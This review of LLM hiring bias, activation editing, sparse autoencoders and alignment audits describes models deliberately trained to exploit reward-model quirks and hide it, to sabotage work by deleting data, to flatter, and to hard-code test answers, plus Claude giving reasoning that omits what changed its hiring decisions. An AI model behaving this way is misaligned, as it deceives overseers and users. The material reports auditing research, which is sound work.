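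Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this method on language models. They took 111 real CVs of people in information technology and changed only the name and other signals of race or gender. They prompted the models to act as a screening agent and answer yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. Each prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement about equal opportunity. They averaged the results over the four instructions.

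The instructions seemed to work in this simple setting. The gaps between groups were under 2 points in all four open models (those whose weights anyone can download), and commercial models showed almost no gaps.

Then the researchers added details that a real employer might include. One version named Meta as the employer, gave the job locations and quoted the company's public page about its culture. With these additions and the same instructions against bias, the open model Mistral Small favoured Black candidates by 11 points, up from 2. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each developed a gap of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with a single word. Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. Across the settings, gaps in interview rates reached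 12 points, and for particular combinations of model, setting and instruction they reached 15.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and female over male ones. The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, but deleting the phrases left the gaps about the same. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

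A college could have the same effect as a name. The researchers removed the names from the CVs and added a line saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges. Georgetown and Howard are in the same city, as are Emory and Morehouse, but the colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so this test alone cannot show that the models were responding to race.

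### Reasons that never mention race

Employers who want to check a model's decision can ask the model to explain its reasoning. Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o to look for mentions of race or gender in the reasoning of models that had shown a gap, and found none.

They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers, in a setting where it recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender for 63 CVs, and its reasoning mentioned neither in any of these cases. One of these CVs described about 20 years of computer work in the military and government. When the candidate was named "Tamika Williams", Claude wrote that the core skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was "Todd Baker", it recommended rejection,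 giving the government background and an outdated format as reasons to doubt that the candidate was good enough.

Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only one. Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations also applies here, even though the model writes this reasoning before its answer, because the text can be plausible and still omit what changed the decision. The bias is visible only when someone compares the two decisions.

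### Moving activations to the midpoint

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal numbers, called activations, while the models read the CVs. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of activations for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios, such as hiring or credit decisions, that describe people of different races. At each layer, average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
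2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction: b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u).
4. Whenever the model reads a new text, move every activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

The researchers repeated the first three steps for gender and applied both edits at every layer and every token. Suppose that activations along the race direction average 6 for one group and 10 for the other. The midpoint is 8, so activations at 9.5 and 6.2 would both move to 8, while their components at right angles to that direction would stay the same.

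Hard debiasing of word vectors sets the component to zero instead. In this example, zero would be far from any value the model normally produces. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the component to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral Small but damaged Gemma-3 so badly that it could not give valid answers.

The midpoint edit reduced the gaps in all four open models to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1 point. It also worked on the CVs with college names, although the directions came from scenarios that did not involve those colleges. This is the best evidence that the models were responding to race in the college test, and not just to the colleges' prestige or location. An earlier edit by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks discuss, removed only about half the bias in two smaller models and transferred poorly to new prompts.

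The edit requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could not apply it to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. An employer using such a model would have to rely on the company that runs it to make the edit.

### What the edit cost

Karvonen and Marks measured each model's general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and recorded how many candidates each model accepted in the realistic setting.

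| Model | Exam score, before | Exam score, after | Candidates accepted, before | Candidates accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Exam scores fell only slightly, except for the smallest model. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to remove, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. The researchers attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. If an edit only moves two groups to a shared rate between their old ones, closing a 12-point gap changes the average by at most 6 points. Closing a gender gap of the same size could add another 6. The edit must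 therefore also have made this model more lenient in general.

### A direction is not a cause

The success of the edit shows that information along the race and gender directions affected the decisions, but not why the models favoured one group or why a page about company culture triggered the preference. Karvonen and Marks tested whether the diversity phrases explained it and found that they did not. They also looked inside the models for features related to race and gender that might predict which models would become biased. The results were suggestive but inconclusive, because there were too few models and too many ways to run the analysis.

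The researchers found the directions by comparing two groups they had chosen, so the directions would not reveal a preference about age, disability or anything else that nobody had labelled. As with the gender direction in word vectors, someone had to name the bias first, and the edit may leave traces of it. The researchers found the bias by comparing the models' answers to matched CVs, and used the models' internals only to reduce it.

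Their tests also left out much of real recruitment. The prompts had no detailed job descriptions, all the CVs were for one line of work, and the comparisons covered only Black and white, male and female applicants.

### Why some studies find the opposite bias

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found a preference for white and male names. They studied embedding models, which do not answer questions. An embedding model turns a whole document into a vector, and a search tool ranks CVs by how close they are to the job advertisement:

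score = cos(vector of the job advertisement, vector of the CV)

A name changes the CV's vector and can therefore change its rank. The different result is most likely due to training. An embedding model learns to place related texts close together, so it can pick up associations between names and occupations, much as the Google News vectors did. A chat model is trained further on people's ratings, which discourage prejudice against minorities and women, and this extra training may overcorrect. Nobody has confirmed this explanation by giving both kinds of model the same test, and the models also differ in age and size.

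Newer embedding models still contain stereotypes. Bai and colleagues measured associations in two of OpenAI's embedding models and in GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. The embedding and answer measures correlated at only 0.36, or 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype, and GPT-4's answers predicted its decisions better than the embeddings did. A company that uses an embedding model to shortlist candidates and a chat model to assess them would need to test both.

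Among chat models, the direction of the bias appears to have changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job postings. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. A similar test of 13 of the models compared male and female names. The table shows results for six of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured white or male names, and the three smallest gaps could be due to chance.

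| Model | Released | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points | Pairs in which only one applicant was accepted, race test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
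| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by slightly more than the 1.6 points found in the 2022 study of employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. Gao and colleagues think changes in the later stage of training are responsible. Their evidence for a change between generations is limited because only one of the models dates from 2023.

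A model can have a race gap near zero and still give answers that depend on applicants' names. The race gap is the number of pairs in which only the white applicant was accepted, minus the number in which only the Black applicant was, divided by the total number of pairs. For GPT-5.4-mini, these counts were 871 and 904, which nearly cancel out, but the answer depended on the name in 7.4% of pairs. Two white names might produce different answers just as often, so the cause could be oversensitivity to small changes in the text, unrelated to race, though this would still harm applicants who lose interviews because of it.

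Gao and colleagues also used a plain prompt that gave the company's name, the job title and the location, with no description of the company's culture and no top-10% rule. They turned reasoning off for newer OpenAI models. Karvonen and Marks saw little bias under these conditions, so the small gaps of the 2026 models might grow in a realistic setting.

Whether a CV has a name at all can also affect its rating. The 2025 audit *Fairness Is Not Enough* compared CVs with and without names. It found that one Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant for a fraud-related job lower ratings when the CV had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or white person. A Claude model rated a well-qualified applicant for a human resources job higher with a male or female name than with none. A test of one job or one prompt can therefore give a misleading picture of a model.

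### Mobley v. Workday

The main US court case about automated screening concerns Workday's recruitment software, which more than 11,500 organisations use. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated because Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026) describes Mobley's claim that the software blocked more than 100 applications before employers considered them.

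In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. In June 2026 Workday lost an attempt to end claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). It had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it would expose the company to the laws of every other state and country.

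On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge not to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of nationwide groups of applicants, which it says could include millions of people. It also asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the arguments. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. It says that two companies built the three disputed features, that the features learned from different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

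Karvonen and Marks's results are relevant to that last argument if Workday's features respond to context as language models do. Adding a description of one employer was enough to create a gap that the same model had not shown before, which supports the idea that customers' versions can behave differently. It also means that finding no gap in one version would be weak evidence about the others.

New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high risk, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the requirements for such systems until at least December 2027 (National Law Review, July 2026). Audits matter because applicants cannot run a matched test. To belong to the group claiming age discrimination in the Workday case, a person must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them,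 and Workday says there is no evidence that it did.

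## Planted flaws in language models and the search for them

Karvonen and Marks had to name race and gender before they could remove them from the hiring models. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help when nobody yet suspects a pattern. They produce a long list of the things a model represents, which people can read without deciding beforehand what to look for. Researchers have mostly tested them on flaws they planted themselves, because then they know the right answer.

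### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers call each position in a layer's list of activations a neuron. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so collecting the texts that raise a neuron most and looking for what they share rarely shows what it represents. A common explanation is that a model represents more properties than it has neurons, so it stores each property as a combination of neurons.

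An invented layer with two neurons can hold three properties this way:

| Property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The text is about nursing | 1 | 0 |
| The text is about a woman | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| The text is in French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A text about a woman, with a strength of 2 for that property, has activations (−1, 1.74), and a French text with the same strength for French has (−1, −1.74). Neuron 1 has the same value for both, so nobody could tell them apart from that neuron alone.

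### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the rows of such a table from the activations. It writes the activations x as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + e

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and f is how strongly that feature is active in the current text. The constant b is the same for every text, and e is the remainder that the features fail to explain. Training adjusts the features to minimise

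|e|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second part is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. In the invented layer, (−1, 1.74) equals both 2 × woman and 3 × woman + 1 × nursing + 1 × French. Neither description leaves a remainder, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favors the first.

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With λ at 0.2, the total is lowest when the strength of "woman" is 1.9 instead of 2. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe newer designs that avoid this, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

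People label the features after training by looking at the texts that activate each one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with 64 times as many features as neurons for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Crowd-workers found the features significantly easier to interpret than neurons. The remainder e still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody can read what the model stores there.

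### Male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues used their features to repair a classifier that reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so a rule based on gender fitted the training data as well as a rule based on profession. The same situation arises when every X-ray of a disease comes from one hospital. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

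On the balanced data, the classifier named the right profession for 61.9% of people. Its answer matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man". It was therefore right about 99% of the female nurses and male professors, who fitted the training pattern, and about 24% of the male nurses and female professors.

The repair method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

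1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's success on the training biographies, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person read each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those features still off.

For the first step, the researchers define m as minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, so a higher m means a worse classifier. The effect of a feature is the change in m when its strength f drops to zero. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they estimate the effect from the slope:

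effect ≈ −f × (slope of m with respect to f)

If a feature has a strength f of 3 and m falls by 0.2 for each unit increase in f, switching the feature off raises m by about 0.6, so the classifier relies on it. The slope can change between f and zero, so the researchers averaged it over ten points in that range.

This left 67 features to examine. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages from a large general text collection that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed when it was switched off. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

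| Classifier | Right profession | Answer matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a classifier ignored gender, its predictions would match gender about half the time. With retraining, SHIFT nearly equalled the oracle without seeing any labelled male nurses or female professors. The researchers also tried the method on neurons but abandoned this because they could interpret essentially none of them. Even when they used the gender labels to choose which neurons to switch off, the result was much worse. Using the labels to choose 55 features gave 88.5% profession accuracy, the same as using human judgements.

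In the training biographies, "woman" and "nurse" always go together, so a reader can't tell from them which one a feature stands for. Lee and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a neuron that might mean "doctor" or "male". The general text collection includes male nurses and women in other jobs, so a reader can use it to tell a "woman" feature from a "nurse" feature.

This works only if the autoencoder learned separate features. Lee and colleagues warn that an autoencoder trained on text in which gender and profession are strongly linked may learn one feature for both, and that editing this feature may fail on text where the link does not hold. They also cite a case where a feature for refusing requests that researchers had identified from chat data did not carry over to web text.

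Marks and colleagues planted the flaw, so they knew that gender was the problem, and they had balanced data to confirm the repair. Gender is also easy to recognise as irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia model would be harder to catch this way. A person checking each feature for relevance would have kept asthma, because it is relevant to pneumonia and only the direction of its effect in the model was dangerous.

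### A language model as the judge

Other researchers have replaced the human judge with a language model. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the five passages that activated a feature most and the five words the feature promoted most. Claude scored from 0 to 4 how closely the feature related to gender and to profession. The researchers compared its scores with their own on 60 examples using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect. Even after they adjusted the instructions, kappa was only 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Claude tended to give a 0 to features that were related to gender or profession.

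Their aim was to compare autoencoders, so they turned the repair into a score:

score = (accuracy after the edit − accuracy before) / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)

The original SHIFT experiment without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. The researchers also tried a version with no judge, which switches off the features that contribute most to a classifier trained to recognise gender. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81. The version without the judge takes seconds, but it needs gender labels, so it can only remove a pattern that someone has already named.

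### Larger models and the same biographies

The profession test has since become standard. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran it on Pythia-70M and on two larger models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts the label directly from a weighted sum of the features instead of estimating causal effects, and penalises the total size of the weights so that most become zero. A person then reads the features with the largest weights and switches off those related to gender. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso's computation took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and left 59 features to read instead of 71.

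The table gives worst-group accuracy. Concept bottleneck probing is a simpler method that applies the idea behind the image concept bottleneck models to the biographies.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8% | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
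| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Oracle | 91.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

On the Gemma models, switching features off was not enough, and much of the gain came from retraining. The simpler method was clearly worse on Pythia-70M, but it was 6.1 points below the best result on Gemma-2-2B and tied for the best on Gemma-2-9B. The case for using features on this task is therefore weaker in larger models than the 2024 experiment suggested.

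An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, applied a similar edit to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP returns mostly men for the query "a photo of a CEO". They trained an autoencoder on face images or captions without labels. They then used labels for gender, age and race to find features that were active for at least 90% of one group and less than 90% of every other group, and switched off the strongest feature for each group. Editing CLIP's handling of text this way lowered its score for occupations from 33.5 to 16.2 on a measure of how far the gender mix of search results is from even. Two earlier methods without an autoencoder scored better, at 14.5 and 10.2.

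### An audit of a model with a secret aim

In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind audit, in which the people searching for a flaw did not know what it was. Chat models learn partly from a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. The predicted rating stands in for what people want, much as cost stood in for illness in the hospital software. If the reward model has quirks, a chat model can learn to exploit them instead of giving users what they want.

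Anthropic's researchers trained a model on invented documents that described 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain unnecessary decimals, end with film recommendations, or remind people to vote. They then trained the model to exploit the quirks and to conceal that it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They did not train it to exploit five of the quirks, but it exploited those too, because it had learned a general tendency to seek high scores from the reward model. When a user asked why it had given a probability in two formats, an early version said the reason was a bias in the reward model. After concealment training, the model said it found the format helpful.

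Four teams investigated Anthropic's original model. Three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. Employers who rent a language model from another company can also only talk to it.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, trick questions and searches of the training data, so their success cannot be attributed to any one method. Searching the data was unusually powerful here because it contained documents describing every quirk, which developers of ordinary models do not have. An auditor could find these documents by guessing the right phrase, which a sparse autoencoder feature could suggest.

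### Replaying the audit with AI agents

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that can play it repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, read its features and search the training data, and it found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early guess. The success rate rose to 42% when another program ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. The researchers found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to the agent's success. They had used the same game while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

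Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues looked for the secret in the rebuilt model with an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary Llama activations. One of the 20 features most active when the model answered responded whenever the model exploited a quirk, whether by adding decimals or recommending films. It also responded to the invented documents. In the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry and machine learning. The researchers recognised its new role because they knew the secret, and they were unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who did not know it.

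Anthropic ran another blind test in January 2026. It trained three models to sabotage the company's work by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two normal models. Anthropic had not trained the sabotaging models to hide, so this task was easier than finding the secret aim.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

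Testing tools on a single planted flaw gives little evidence of which ones work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter the user in every answer. Others show their behaviour only in certain conversations, for example by subtly favouring Russia's interests when they discuss policy. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents about it, and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

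An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a program that has the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a program that has the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
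| Chat, plus a program that starts many of the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In each of the three best tools, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts and runs them all, without examining the internals of the model being tested. The agent did no better than with ordinary chat when it had to write such prompts itself. These tools can expose training data. When one model was made to write user messages, it produced users who claimed to work for Anthropic, which led the agent to the model's hidden behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

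Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they clearly helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With ordinary chat, the agent discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features about regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8. Two of the prompt-writing programs still did better, leading to success in 15 runs each.

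Another model writes fake solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. For this model, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent saw the feature but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measured the same gap in a simulated audit. They trained two small models, one with toxic comments in its data and one without. A language model acting as the auditor saw an input and up to five of the most important features, and had to identify which model it was auditing. An ideal reader could have got about 96% of the possible improvement from three features. The simulated auditor gained nothing from one or two features, 2 percentage points from three and 4 from five. It made little use of the information it was given, as happened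 with the explanations of image classifiers.

The way a model was trained affected the agent's success more than the choice of tools did. Across all the tools in *AuditBench*, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which kind a real flawed model would resemble. They note that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of it, so planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

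### Simpler methods and unstable features

Critics of sparse autoencoders argue that simpler tools often work as well. The usual comparison is with a probe, a linear classifier trained directly on a model's activations to recognise a named property. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes built from autoencoder features with ordinary probes on a large collection of datasets. It found that the advantages earlier work had reported for features were "illusory" when the ordinary probes were strong enough. The researchers' own first results had favoured features too, until they added stronger comparisons. Features also performed poorly when the data changed, and they failed to capture complex concepts.

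Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers build the ordinary probe. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, some studies that favoured features gave that probe only the activations for the last word of a text. The advantage of features shrank when the probe could combine the activations for all the words.

Sparse-autoencoder features also do poorly at steering a model's output. In a test that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language while staying on topic. They did this by adding the difference between the average representations of two languages. The method scored 84.5 when they computed the difference from raw activations and 42.3 when they computed it from sparse-autoencoder features. The two best scores came from different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap.

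This kind of edit, called steering, also has the side effects that Lee and colleagues warn about. The honesty edit in *AuditBench* made models admit to misconduct they had not committed, and the agent then wasted effort on false leads. That edit used a direction computed from honest and dishonest answers, so the problem is not specific to sparse autoencoders.

Lamsiyah and colleagues list further reasons for caution about what features mean:

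- A narrow feature can take over part of a broad one. If the autoencoder has a feature for nuns, its feature for women may stay inactive on a biography of a nun, so an inactive feature does not prove that the model ignores the property.
- Autoencoders trained on the activations of a model with random weights sometimes get similar scores for interpretability. A readable feature may therefore reflect patterns in the text that are present before any training.
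- An edit can succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. Changing the model's answer by changing a feature does not prove that the feature produced the original answer.

The last point also applies to SHIFT. Switching off the 55 features made the classifier fairer, which is enough for a repair. It is weaker evidence that those features were the only reason the classifier relied on gender, since the remainder e may also have contributed.

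### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on flaws that no one had planted. Their program collected 30 responses to each prompt and flagged unexpected behaviour. It then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding mistake because a function's input names misled it.

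The researchers then showed another agent the prompt, the response, the odd behaviour and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder translates activations into text and, according to Transformer Circuits Thread, learns to do so by trying to rebuild the activations from its own description.

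No tool improved the agents' predictions, as agents that read only the prompt and response predicted the outcomes at least as well. The tools' output usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which a reader could already see in the text, but it almost never showed that one had caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive. They add that most of the behaviours were simple, and that the tools might do better on complicated ones, such as writing code to deceive a grader.

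Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that comparing them with probes misses their purpose, which is to give people features to explore before they suspect anything specific. Probes need examples of a property that someone has already named. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that features can still help with such exploration. The 2026 test of natural behaviours does not refute the defenders' argument, because the agents started with both the behaviour and a possible cause.

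*AuditBench* is a fairer test of the autoencoder's features, since the agent had to work out what was wrong without a hint. The features pointed to scepticism about AI regulation, but on average they added little, and programs that asked the model many varied questions found more. The autoencoder was a general one trained on the ordinary Llama model. A more capable agent might also have followed up the feature about programming contests.

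Published case studies rarely show how much the tools add. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic often uses the tools to evaluate its new models, and that most of the resulting case studies do not report what an investigator would have concluded from the transcript alone.

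## People shown a discriminatory model with explanations

The auditors in those tests were AI agents, which sometimes saw a useful clue and did not use it. People also make limited use of explanations, as Adebayo and colleagues found with heat maps. Other researchers have shown people models that discriminate by race or sex, and models simple enough to display in full.

### A rule that failed every Black man

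Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used records of 20,000 people who took the bar exam for new lawyers between 1991 and 1997. Their model used a single rule, which predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right for 93.7% of candidates, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right for 94.8%. These predictions differ only for Black men, so most of the Black men must have passed.

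The researchers recruited 83 people online and showed each of them eight candidates. For each candidate, participants saw the model's prediction and then judged whether the candidate would pass. The amount of information varied between three groups:

- 28 people saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the "AI system".
- 27 people also saw figures on the model's overall accuracy.
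- 28 people saw all of this plus charts of how the candidate's scores compared with other people's, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

All the information was correct. Correll and colleagues call it "trust junk", a term from earlier work for displays that raise trust without any meaningful connection to the model.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also agreed with it more often when it was wrong (89.3% compared with 75.3%). Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group that saw least. On a scale from 1 to 7, the group that saw least rated the model's fairness across races 3.9, and the other two groups rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

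In the group that saw the least, 12 of the 28 people noted possible problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule, though three people got part of it, for example by naming race together with family income, which the model ignored.

The display included every feature in the data, even race and gender, which gave the false impression that the model used them all. The researchers left out anything that would show which features mattered, such as importance scores or fairness statistics. For the three similar candidates, they gave the real exam results instead of the model's predictions. Those predictions could have revealed that the model fails every Black man.

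No group saw the rule itself, so the experiment tested how people interpret information about a hidden model. Defenders of readable models can cite the result, because anyone who read the one-line rule would see at once that it was discriminatory. But the groups were small, and the fullest display combined several kinds of information, so it is unclear which of them made people more trusting.

### Fairwashing

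Correll and colleagues say that their display "fairwashed" the model. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes a more deliberate version, in which a company facing an audit of an unfair black box searches for a readable model that copies most of the black box's decisions but scores better on a measure of fairness. The company then shows the auditor this copy as the explanation. The paper includes a program, LaundryML, that does the search.

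The bar-exam rule shows how easy the trick can be. Let b be the percentage of all candidates who are Black men, and f the percentage who are Black men and failed the exam. Compared with passing everyone, the rule gains f correct predictions and loses b − f. Its accuracy is therefore

94.8 + f − (b − f) = 93.7, so b = 1.1 + 2f

In total, 5.2% of candidates failed, so f is at most 5.2 and b at most 11.5. A company could explain the rule with the model "everyone passes", which would match at least 88.5% of its decisions and treat all groups alike. All of the discrimination is in the remaining cases. Rudin's objection to explanations that agree with a model 90% of the time applies here too, but in this case someone chose which decisions the explanation gets wrong.

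Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that a fairwashed copy can also justify later decisions it was not built to explain, and that the method can transfer from one black box to another. They expect fairwashing to be hard to detect. To estimate the risk, they calculate the range of unfairness among the closest copies of a black box. If the range is wide, a fair-looking copy is weak evidence that the original is fair. An auditor who can read the model that makes the decisions does not have this problem.

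### Loan decisions with sex in plain view

People do better when the display shows how much the discriminatory input counts. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran a series of surveys with 818 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning. Participants saw seven loan decisions by a model that used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, the model gave loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One of the seven examples compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got different decisions.

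Each group saw the decisions explained by a different kind of chart. The researchers scored how well people understood the model by asking what it would decide, which input mattered most, and which inputs pushed the decision each way. They also measured how biased people thought the model was and how much they trusted it. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, although the correlation was weak (−0.28).

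People who understood the model better seem to have trusted it less because they noticed its bias. Each extra point of understanding went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.63 points of trust for each point of understanding. Once the researchers accounted for perceived bias, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

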